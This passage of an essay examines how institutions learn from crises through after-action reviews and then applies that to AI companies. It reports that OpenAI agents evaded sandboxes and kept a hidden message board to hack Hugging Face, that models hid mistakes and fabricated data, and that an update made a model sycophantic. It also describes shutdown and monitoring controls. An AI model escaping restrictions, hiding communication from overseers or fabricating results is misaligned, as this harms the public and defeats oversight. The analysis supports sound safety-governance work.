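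Even the Army often fails to follow its own review method. *A Team Training Field Research Study* notes that leaders often hurry through reviews and focus on what the team could have done better, saying little about what went well and why.

### What the experiments measured

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have tested whether reviews improve performance. Both report an effect size called d:

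d = (average score with reviews − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary from one person or team to another. A d of 0 would mean that reviews made no difference, and a d of 1 would mean that they raised the average score by one standard deviation.

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli's earlier meta-analysis, published in 2013, combined 46 samples and found an effect size (d) of 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, the average performer with reviews would do better than about 75 percent of performers without them.

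People usually summarize this result as an improvement of 20 to 25 percent, and Allen and colleagues repeat the higher figure. The percentages match how far the average performer moves up the ranking, from the middle to about the 75th percentile, not a 25 percent gain in speed or accuracy. Suppose teams without reviews take 40 minutes on average to pass on a warning, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A d of 0.67 would cut the average by 17 percent, to about 33 minutes. If the standard deviation were 4 minutes, the same d would save less than 3 minutes, or 7 percent.

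*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) is larger than the earlier meta-analysis. It combined 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found an effect size (d) of 0.79. This would put the average performer with reviews at about the 79th percentile of those without them. The figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it also counts outcomes such as attitudes and knowledge.

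Researchers know less about which features of a review make it work. In the 2013 analysis, reviews with a facilitator had a d of 0.75, against 0.25 for those without one, but only two samples clearly lacked a facilitator. Team reviews seemed to work better when researchers measured the performance of the whole team (1.20) than when they measured its individual members (0.41), but without two extreme results the figure for whole teams fell to 0.55. Effects were also larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58).

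Keiser and Arthur's findings partly conflict with these. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews*, a summary for child welfare agencies, reports that teams did better when they led their own reviews, while individuals did better with an expert. Objective records such as video or documents generally made reviews more effective, although video had made little difference in the 2013 analysis. The amount of structure in a review did not matter. An AI company should probably not worry much about the format, but it should certainly use its logs, which take almost no effort to bring to the meeting.

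The conditions in these studies were very different from an institutional crisis. Of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis, 40 came from simulations. The average session lasted 18 minutes, the average team had about five members, and people typically repeated a similar task soon afterwards. The six samples from real work had a d of 0.56, which is encouraging but based on very little evidence. QIC-WD notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, and *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* describes research on the long-term effects as "meager".

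The tasks also differ in what it takes to act on a lesson. A soldier who learns to study a route more carefully can do so the next day without asking anyone. A company that learns it needs a second team on call at night has to find the money, persuade managers who would rather spend it on something else, and hire people. Five people can't do any of this in an 18-minute discussion. For reviews of real emergencies, practitioners have to rely mostly on experience. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* bases its advice on its authors' more than 15 years of conducting and studying reviews, and explains that much of the evidence never appears in peer-reviewed journals.

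### Reviewing what went well

A company that reviews only its failures will seldom examine a near miss, because most near misses look like successes. Managers seem to focus on failures by default. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) cites earlier research in which the worse an event's outcome was, the more managers wanted to study it.

Ellis and Davidi tested the value of reviewing successes in a study of 98 soldiers from an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorized a route with about five points, then tried to find them alone, as quickly as possible and without a map. After each exercise, a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with the soldier. In one company the commanders asked only about failures, as the unit usually did. In the other they also asked about the decisions that had led to success.

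Both companies improved over the week even though the exercises became harder each day, but the one that also reviewed its successes improved faster. The evidence is not strong. The companies' average scores did not differ significantly, and the difference in their rates of improvement was borderline significant (p of about 0.05). The army also would not allow the researchers to assign soldiers individually or leave one group without reviews. The two companies trained a week apart, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

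Interviews with ten soldiers from each company suggest why reviewing successes might help. At first, soldiers named more causes, and more links between causes, when explaining their failures than when explaining their successes, but this difference gradually disappeared. Ellis and Davidi point out that successful events often contain errors, and that people who look closely at a success may discover that it was accidental, and so a near miss.

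When an event causes no harm, the most useful thing to find out is probably what prevented it. A company can expect a safeguard that worked as designed to work again, but if someone noticed the problem by chance, the next person may not. In July 2026, the High Court in London recorded that submissions on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The CPS thought generative AI might have invented them and blamed inadequate checking. The false citations did not affect the outcome, but they passed from one document to another and survived an early stage of the case before somebody spotted them.

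The CPS apologized and reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. An opinion piece on the public-service website Apolitical calls the review proportionate but notes that it only tests whether the lawyer had repeated the mistake. Other lawyers may still be working the same way, and their next false citation may reach a judge.

Reviewers can also work out how close an event came to disaster. In February 2025, the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. People had described the collision as a minor "fender bender", according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*. The Navy's investigators concluded that an impact 100 feet further forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were sleeping, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps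 during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. In Dillon's terms, their conclusion changed the collision from a resilient near miss to a vulnerable one.

### Why lessons stay on paper

The same lessons have kept appearing in American emergency services' reviews for decades. Official reports on Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the September 11 attacks in 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 all describe confusion over command. To find out why the lessons recur, Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, studied reports on major incidents and spent a day with eleven experienced incident managers. One manager recalled that when people at a disaster ask who is in charge, the usual answer is "Of what?" The group easily named five recurring problems: command, communications, planning, supplies, and informing the public.

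This doesn't prove that nobody learned anything. Large disasters will always strain command and communications, so reports would probably mention that strain even if responders had improved a great deal. Donahue and Tuohy describe their study as exploratory and did not use a formal method to classify the lessons. But their conclusion has some support. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* draws on a separate review of 90 American reports on a pandemic and three hurricanes, which also found common problems.

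Fear of blame is one reason reviews can fail to change practice. The incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that admitting mistakes was politically dangerous, so agencies removed the details that would have made their reports useful. A sentence like "The decision to continue took longer than desirable" protects everyone involved in a late decision, but it doesn't show readers how to make the next one faster.

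The people under review may also have power over those reviewing them. An executive who ignored a warning may choose who investigates, approve the final text and decide who gets promoted. This power can influence a review even if nobody makes a threat. *We train hard so why don't we always learn*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, describes a review in which the people at the front ignored or argued with anyone who spoke up from the back row, and everyone else was soon waiting for the meeting to end.

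Even a frank report can fail if nobody has to act on it. Donahue and Tuohy found that agencies rarely followed a lesson with a specific correction, then training, and then a measure of whether it had worked. Writing the report made people feel they had learned, but under stress they went back to their old habits. Politicians had often turned to other issues by the time a report came out. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realized with horror that the team was "discovering" mistakes it had made twice before.

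Other institutions dismiss the lesson because it comes from somewhere else. *Distancing Through Differencing*, by Cook and Woods, describes how people who hear about an accident focus on the differences, real or imagined, between that place and their own. Their case is a chemical fire that started during maintenance at a large high-technology plant and was put out automatically by safety systems. The plant was well run by almost any standard, but managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of a precursor event, one that warns of something worse. An incident manager interviewed by Donahue and Tuohy similarly said that agencies think "it won't happen here".

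An AI company reading about OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 could find many differences from its own situation. It may not use ExploitGym, it may have stricter sandboxes, and its agents may have no shared service to use as a message board. Some of these differences may be good reasons to worry less. To avoid distancing, reviewers could ask whether each one would have prevented the harm. Stricter sandboxes might have prevented it, but using a different evaluation would not have helped the leaders learn what their on-call staff had seen in June.

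Distancing can happen inside one company too. Huber et al. (2009), in *Learning from organizational incidents*, studied a chemical company that had almost no recent incidents but was badly prepared for future risks. Its small units learned from their own incidents, but the lessons did not spread to the rest of the company.

### Two cases in which practice changed

In 1999, two students attacked Columbine High School in Colorado. Within eighteen months, according to Donahue and Tuohy, every police tactical team in the United States had changed its procedure for dealing with a gunman who is still shooting. They say this happened because parents everywhere were frightened for their children, the local police admitted they had handled the attack badly, and a national law enforcement network sent the new procedure to every department. By contrast, firefighters waited five years for teams dedicated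 to rescuing trapped colleagues, although many in the field already knew such teams were necessary and firefighters kept dying without them.

Nigeria's reviews of its response to Lassa fever, a viral disease, also seem to have led to action. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews* matched recommendations from the 2016–17 outbreak with measures that the next year's report described as done. The disease is seasonal, which may have given officials a reason to finish the work. The evidence comes from the officials' own reports, but it fits the expectation that people are more likely to act on a lesson when they know roughly when they will need it. An AI company could get some of the same effect by including a date for the next unannounced test in its action plan, with the date known only to the person running the test.

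### Three remedies

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different reason for inaction.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reporting | Fear of blame | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Independent investigators | The power of the people under review | The investigators can only recommend changes |
| Tracking actions until they are complete | Recommendations without owners | People mark actions complete when the problem remains |

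The best-known confidential reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States, which began in April 1976. NASA (2021) traces it to a case in which pilots reported a danger to their own company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system and gives people who report some protection from penalties. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

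NASA removes names before it shares a report. Its analysts, who each have at least ten years' experience in aviation, combine reports from different people about the same event. They use the reports for safety alerts, a newsletter and discussions with regulators. The system had 65,656 reports in 2020, more than half of them from airline flight crews (NASA, 2021). NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that the best way to find out why people did something is to ask them, and that they will usually answer if nobody will learn who they are.

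Under the FAA policy set out in CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the protection applies only if the pilot sends the report within ten days and has not been found in violation of the rules in the previous five years. It does not cover cases that show a lack of competence. Other industries have borrowed the idea, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* mentions nuclear power, shipping and medicine.

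Staff also need to know what to report. In interviews for the Railway Association of Canada's *Near Miss Insights from Interviews in Canadian Rail* (2023), one participant said that employees who were unsure whether an event was a near miss were less likely to report it. Some railways wrote a formal definition, while others let staff report the event under any heading. The second approach would probably suit an AI company better, since its strangest events are the least likely to fit a definition.

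Reporting near misses doesn't guarantee that practice will change. Pilots had reported close calls between helicopters and commercial aircraft near Washington for years, without meaningful changes, before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* cites federal investigators' data showing 15,214 such close calls from October 2021 to December 2024, about 1.6 percent of commercial operations. A doctoral thesis by Woodier questions how much hospitals learn directly from near misses, but finds them more useful in industries where they are part of a wider system for managing safety.

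The US Department of Defense asked for advice on this problem, including how to turn near misses into changes in areas such as training. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), at the research organization CNA, compared how the military and other employers collect near-miss data. They interviewed 13 experts from industries such as healthcare, construction and warehousing, and six who knew the military's own systems, which included separate ones for cranes, bird strikes and parachute drops. Specialists can easily use separate records, but it might be hard for anyone to see a weakness common to all of them. Interviews are a reasonable way to collect good ideas, but they cannot measure how many accidents each idea prevents.

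Independent investigators are better placed than a company's own staff to question its executives. Several countries have created boards by law to investigate major industrial disasters, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*. But the same publication cites the complaint of Trevor Kletz, a pioneer of chemical safety, that accidents keep happening even though people know how to prevent them, and another report, however good, would not solve that problem. Investigators also tend to arrive after serious harm, so they would not examine most of the near misses that a company could have learned from without such harm.

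Tracking actions addresses the work that reports leave undone. Nuclear plants have corrective-action programs that find problems and track them until they are fixed, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes self-assessment within these programs as one established way of staying alert. However, managers may start to care more about the number of completed actions than about safety. They can finish "remind staff of the procedure" in an afternoon, whereas rebuilding a sandbox might take a year and make their figures look bad. Someone outside the team should therefore decide when an action is complete, preferably after testing it.

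If an AI company could adopt only one of these remedies, tracking would probably be the best choice, because it costs little and makes the others more useful. Tracking would not help much, though, if staff had been too afraid to raise the real problem in the review.

### Candour and accountability

People speak more freely about their mistakes when nobody can punish them for what they say, but the public also has an interest in punishing some mistakes. Investigators have not found an easy way to reconcile the two. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2026), which considers how boards should investigate cyberattacks, lists blame and transparency among the tensions that persist in public reporting.

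To encourage candour, Donahue and Tuohy want a law that would exempt reports to a national lessons system from freedom-of-information requests and restrict their use in lawsuits, regulatory enforcement and employment decisions. Without it, they argue, lawyers may forbid agencies to take part, and any reports that agencies do submit will be too vague to be useful. The National Safety Council similarly describes a "just culture", in which people can provide safety information without fear of blame and may even be rewarded for it.

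One argument for accountability is that people who were harmed may need a review's findings to learn what happened or to seek compensation. A company could also use a promise of confidentiality to hide reckless decisions. Secrecy removes some of the pressure to change, and the Columbine reforms were fast partly because the public was watching and the police admitted their failure openly. It is much harder to justify protecting a chief executive who overruled a safety team than an airline pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, because the chief executive has far more power over safety in the rest of the industry.

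Both sides have a point, and separating what happened from why people did it reduces their disagreement. A company could leave its logs, the sequence of events and the action plan open to regulators and courts, while protecting what staff say in interviews. Aviation's conditions are also a sensible model, since they protect an honest mistake reported promptly but give less help to repeat offenders. Protecting interviews could still deprive a court of the best evidence of what someone was thinking when it has to decide whether that person was reckless.

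An AI company's logs can show when an alert arrived and who let a run continue, but not why. That person may have misread the alert, feared an angry manager or not known that stopping was allowed, and each of these would need a different remedy. Lawyers will probably advise staff to explain as little as possible, because AI companies now face lawsuits and subpoenas. The outside assessors that some companies have let in might get better answers by interviewing staff, but only if the staff knew beforehand who could read their answers.

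## What AI companies did after their own small crises

OpenAI has had three small crises since 2023: a fight over who ran the company, an update that made its chatbot flatter people, and a break-in by its own agents. In December 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic faced a fourth, when the US government asked them to stop some of their research. These cases resemble an AI emergency more closely than hurricanes or bank runs do. Because the first three all happened at OpenAI, it also had a chance to apply what it learned from one to the next.

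| Episode | What had to be decided | Who decided | How long it took | Review so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board crisis, November 2023 | Whether to dismiss the chief executive, then whether to take him back | The directors | Five days from the dismissal to a deal on his return | A law firm's, which OpenAI summarized in public |
| Flattering update, April 2025 | Whether to release it, then whether to withdraw it | OpenAI's managers | Four days from first release to the start of the withdrawal | OpenAI's own account |
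| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Whether to stop evaluations in which agents were misbehaving | On-call staff, then senior leaders | Almost eight weeks from the first sighting | OpenAI's report and a short outside investigation |
| Cryptography request, December 2026 | Whether to pause research | Presumably the leaders of both companies | Not public | None yet |

### The board crisis of November 2023

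On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company until Sunday, when the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. On Monday, Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him. By late Tuesday, OpenAI had a deal for Altman's return and a new board.

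The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. It found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without warning key people outside the board or hearing Altman's side, and that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

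The last finding would be useful in almost any emergency. Before ordering a model offline, for example, a board should ask who will object and what the company will do if half the engineers refuse. But OpenAI didn't publish the full review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered how the directors reached their decision hour by hour.

OpenAI added three experienced directors and gave Altman back his board seat. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Most of these changes are prevention, because they make the same dispute less likely. Some may work as avoidance, because directors who remember what happened to the board that fired Altman may hesitate to overrule a popular chief executive. In an AI emergency, they might have to do so if the chief executive refused to stop a dangerous project.

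The clearest gain in capacity came later in 2024, when the board gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a model's release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody seems to have doubted who was in charge of OpenAI in July 2026. This may support Altman's belief that the board crisis had left the company more resilient, but only weakly, because the leaders were not divided this time. The trouble began several levels below the board, among people the 2024 reforms had hardly affected.

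### The flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

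OpenAI withdrew the update fairly quickly, but its decision to release it is more instructive. According to the company's May 2 account, the automated tests had looked good before the release, and people who tried the update in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Managers relied on the test and trial results, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

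OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior could block a release even when its metrics were good. It also planned to test for flattery, run a trial phase with volunteers, and give more weight to experts' hands-on checks. The new tests are prevention, but the rule about behavior is closer to capacity because it lets someone stop a release over a problem that nobody has learned to measure.

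That lesson might have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff found agents misusing an internal service and advised that the run could continue. As in 2025, people had noticed something odd but had no rule that this was reason enough to stop. But OpenAI had written the 2025 lesson as a rule about releases, while this run was an evaluation, and the people involved were probably different. It looks like a failure of far transfer, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the responders knew about the earlier rule.

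OpenAI also learned that it is harder to withdraw a model people like. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. A dangerous model could easily have loyal users too, and OpenAI got no practice at disappointing them in April, when almost everybody welcomed the withdrawal.

### Three warnings before the break-in

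OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team noticed the agents' message board in late May 2026, and on-call responders traced an alert to it on June 27. On July 5, security staff began repairing the service that hosted the board, and the repair incidentally erased the messages.

Part of the explanation is that nobody in particular was responsible for dealing with the behavior. A researcher may see agents leaving each other notes as a curious result of training. A security engineer may see the same event as odd traffic from a hacking test, where odd traffic is normal. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that behavior like this may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it may take several kinds of specialist. On July 5 the security staff competently handled a compromised server,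 which was the part of the problem they were trained to recognize.

Carrying on was also the default, and each earlier sighting had ended without visible harm, so near-miss bias may have made the next one look more ordinary. This is a guess, because OpenAI has published nothing about what the responders were thinking.

Before the incident, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on critical safety incidents that covers steps from detection and triage to external reporting. The company also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. These could help only once somebody decided that a few files on an internal server were the kind of event they covered.

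The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a harsher view in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, arguing that staff saw the message board more than once and chose not to interfere, halt the work, or tell their superiors. OpenAI's wording supports this for June 27, when responders clearly made a choice, but for May it establishes only that a team observed the activity. The difference affects the remedy, because a rule requiring escalation should help if the team considered raising an alarm and decided against it, but they might not think of the rule if it never occurred to them that there was a decision to make.

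### How the response ran

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried that the intruder had taken its data. On July 20, after an alert the day before, OpenAI found the connection to its own agents and immediately told Hugging Face. It announced its involvement on July 21.

Once OpenAI knew what it was dealing with, it responded quickly. Teams from across the company worked on the problem with outside specialists and reported regularly to senior executives. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the hacking evaluation from running anywhere. Compared with the previous weeks, this response suggests that the company could act quickly once an emergency was clear but had trouble recognizing it before then.

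Shutting down the model took longer. By July 23, staff had locked away the weights and reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found another version still running with little traffic and shut that down too. If a model were trying to hide, a company that needed ten days to find every running copy would be in serious difficulty.

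### The review and its critics

Two days after the announcement, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, was avoiding journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune. The company promised a technical report without giving a date and published it on August 26, which is quick for a review of such a complicated event. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the 37-page report as evidence of significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI had acknowledged some of this in a blog post published with the report, saying that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

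Mowshowitz found the report corporate and short on reflection, and objected that it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The complaint about the models is a little unfair, since the blog post published the same day quotes the agents at length. The lack of employees' reasoning is more serious for anyone who wants to learn about decisions. The report records what on-call staff advised on June 27, but not what they believed, whom they consulted, or whether they knew they were allowed to stop the run, so readers at other companies cannot tell what to fix at their own.

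Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts lean the other way and think basic security controls could have prevented many of these events. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than expected. The dispute matters less for crisis capacity than it may seem, because either way the people who saw the agents' behavior did not get the news to those who could act on it.

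OpenAI also let in outside investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes under the same title that they concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. All three early warnings fall outside that week, and so does the response that began on July 19. The investigators learned a good deal about what the agents did but had little opportunity to examine the human decisions.

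OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the company improved the system's ability to spot such behavior after learning what had happened. More importantly, responders had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, investigated it, and let the run continue. The alert OpenAI describes would have helped only if they had made a different decision.

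### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

The August report promised that OpenAI would centralize its response to misbehaving models, set triggers according to severity, name the teams that must respond, and clarify who makes which decision. These are the right subjects, since the failures from May to July mostly involved them. Events from September onward give a first idea of whether practice changed.

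The best evidence comes from another escape, on September 20, when an agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. The table compares this response with the earlier alerts, all of which came on a weekend.

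| Alert | What responders did | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Investigated and advised that no stop was needed | It continued |
| July 5 | Took the affected service offline the same day | Evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Began stopping evaluations after about five and a half hours | OpenAI halted some training for two weeks |
| September 20 | Stopped the work after about two and a half hours | OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 |

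Detection had clearly improved, and so had the decision about restarting. In July the company resumed its evaluations two days after finding a compromised service. In September it waited eleven days, looked for the cause, and added two independent barriers, although the escape was much less serious.

The decision to stop may still have been slow by OpenAI's own standard. If its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applied on September 20, the pause was due about 48 minutes after the escape and came more than an hour and a half late. The rule may not have applied, because the agent's task involved searching for information. Responders could have classed the alert as less severe, or needed time to establish that the contact was forbidden. The reason the pause took as long as it did would be especially useful to know, but it is missing from the public account.

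The September incident was also an easy test, because the same company faced a similar problem only two months after July, when everybody still remembered it. It shows that lessons from one incident can carry over to a similar one, but the response to a different emergency, with newer staff, could go worse.

By November, OpenAI had built the quick shutdown tool it had promised, called Control Room. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers who wrote the program did not include an off switch. The most advanced models also stop if Control Room fails. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the wider approach, which relies on different safeguards in research, internal use and public release.

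Thirty-five seconds is less than half a percent of the two and a half hours that the September stop took. Almost all of the delay in an emergency will therefore come from people working out what is happening and whether to act. The automatic stop removes that delay for the kind of escape OpenAI has already had. For anything unfamiliar, the response still depends on whoever answers the page, and OpenAI does not seem to have published which behavior triggers which response, or who may overrule whom.

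In its September 28 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that nobody should continue a major training run that rewards models for completing tasks without first writing a structured argument that it is safe. This would shift the burden of proof more generally, by changing the default from continuing to stopping, which Argyris would call double-loop learning. OpenAI calls the guidelines early and the full standard an aspiration, so they are not yet evidence of changed practice.

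The long pauses are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the two-week halt in the summer to both the break-in and evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the break-in was not the main cause. The halt therefore shows that OpenAI will make a large sacrifice for safety, but not that a small crisis taught it to. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so cutting it will be tempting in a quiet year.

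### Learning to disclose

OpenAI became more open after outsiders embarrassed it. On September 4, nine days after the August report, a group of researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The company admitted the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

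OpenAI published the standards on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more incidents. In one, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another, a model made up earnings figures it could not find. The earliest incident had happened the previous October. Any employee may now propose an incident for disclosure and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve.

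A disclosure rule could help indirectly in an emergency, although it does not by itself give a company the ability to act. Staff who get used to flagging odd behavior for publication may also mention it sooner to the people who can stop a run. With such a rule, the team that saw the message board in May would have had somewhere to report it.

Other companies had a chance to learn from the same event. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones for underlying causes, ideally with independent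 researchers. A shared log would make it much easier to see whether other companies had adopted one company's fix.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted a small team that coordinated with it to handle any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found with the help of AI. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and much else, so a serious weakness could affect almost everyone.

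In their joint statement of December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because others may well make the same discoveries.

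It is far too early to judge this decision. If the weaknesses stay secret and somebody repairs them in time, people will praise the companies' judgment, and if thieves exploit one in March, the same choice will look reckless. That is why a review should begin now, before outcome bias sets in. It should record:

- when each company first understood that a finding was dangerous, and how long it took to tell the government;
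- whether the NSA made a request or claimed a legal power to give an order, and who received it;
- which options the leaders considered, including a short pause, and who disagreed;
- how likely they thought it was that others would find the same weaknesses, and how soon;
- who can still see the findings, and who checks that list;
- what new information would make them stop the research after all.

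In particular, the companies need to write down their forecasts at once, since nobody will remember them accurately in a year. A sealed copy with an independent custodian would protect secrets and prevent later editing. The companies would also learn from comparing their two records. If one took a day to decide whom to call and the other took a week, that difference could matter more in the next emergency than anything about cryptography.

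The companies noticed a danger, reached the right part of government, and produced a common position. This suggests real capacity, since institutions can't take any of those steps for granted. But the companies had apparently found the problem themselves and had time to think about it, so the episode tested them less than a leak at midnight would have.

### What lawsuits and subpoenas do to reviews

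Anyone who writes an honest incident review at an AI company must now expect a hostile lawyer to read it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in in the week the technical report appeared, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents, Sabin reported. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

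If a company can be held liable for "foreseeable" harm, it has a reason not to admit that it missed a warning. An admission like "we had a warning in May and should have acted on it" is often the most valuable sentence in an incident review, but it is also the one a plaintiff would most like to find. OpenAI published two versions of this admission on the same day. In the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the blog post they "should have". The difference may be an accident of editing, but a reviewer who expected a lawsuit would have an obvious reason to prefer "could".

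OpenAI involved lawyers early in its response. According to the technical report, outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were retained to assist the company's outside counsel. Companies often arrange investigations this way because the law may let them keep work done for their lawyers out of court. This normal precaution can also keep the findings from the engineers who most need them.

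Legal pressure also has benefits. A request to preserve documents stops anyone from deleting an embarrassing chat log. A court could also obtain what the published report leaves out, such as the messages that on-call staff exchanged on June 27. OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026 came after subpoenas and bad publicity, and the company probably would not have published six old incidents that month if nobody had been asking. But legal pressure may harm the review of the next incident more than the review of the last one, since staff who have watched colleagues testify may write less down.

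The FTC and the states could reduce the damage without giving up their cases. They might, for example, treat a prompt and complete review as a reason for a smaller penalty, as aviation regulators do for pilots who report honest mistakes. Until they do, a company's lawyers can usually argue that a vague review is safest.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have also given outsiders access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models and their risks. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information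 and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor already in the building has a large advantage over one who arrives after a disaster. The investigators of the July break-in had six days to examine a week of events. A resident assessor could have heard about the message board in May, asked a naive question, and perhaps carried the answer to another team. Resident assessors also see near misses that never become public, and they can compare incidents over a year to find out whether a promised change lasted.

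The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is. Examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. AI companies invited their assessors, negotiated what they may examine, and can probably end the agreements. The assessors know more about models than organizations, so they may pay more attention to why an agent escaped than to why a manager continued the test. Engineers may also speak less freely to an outsider whose notes a court might demand.

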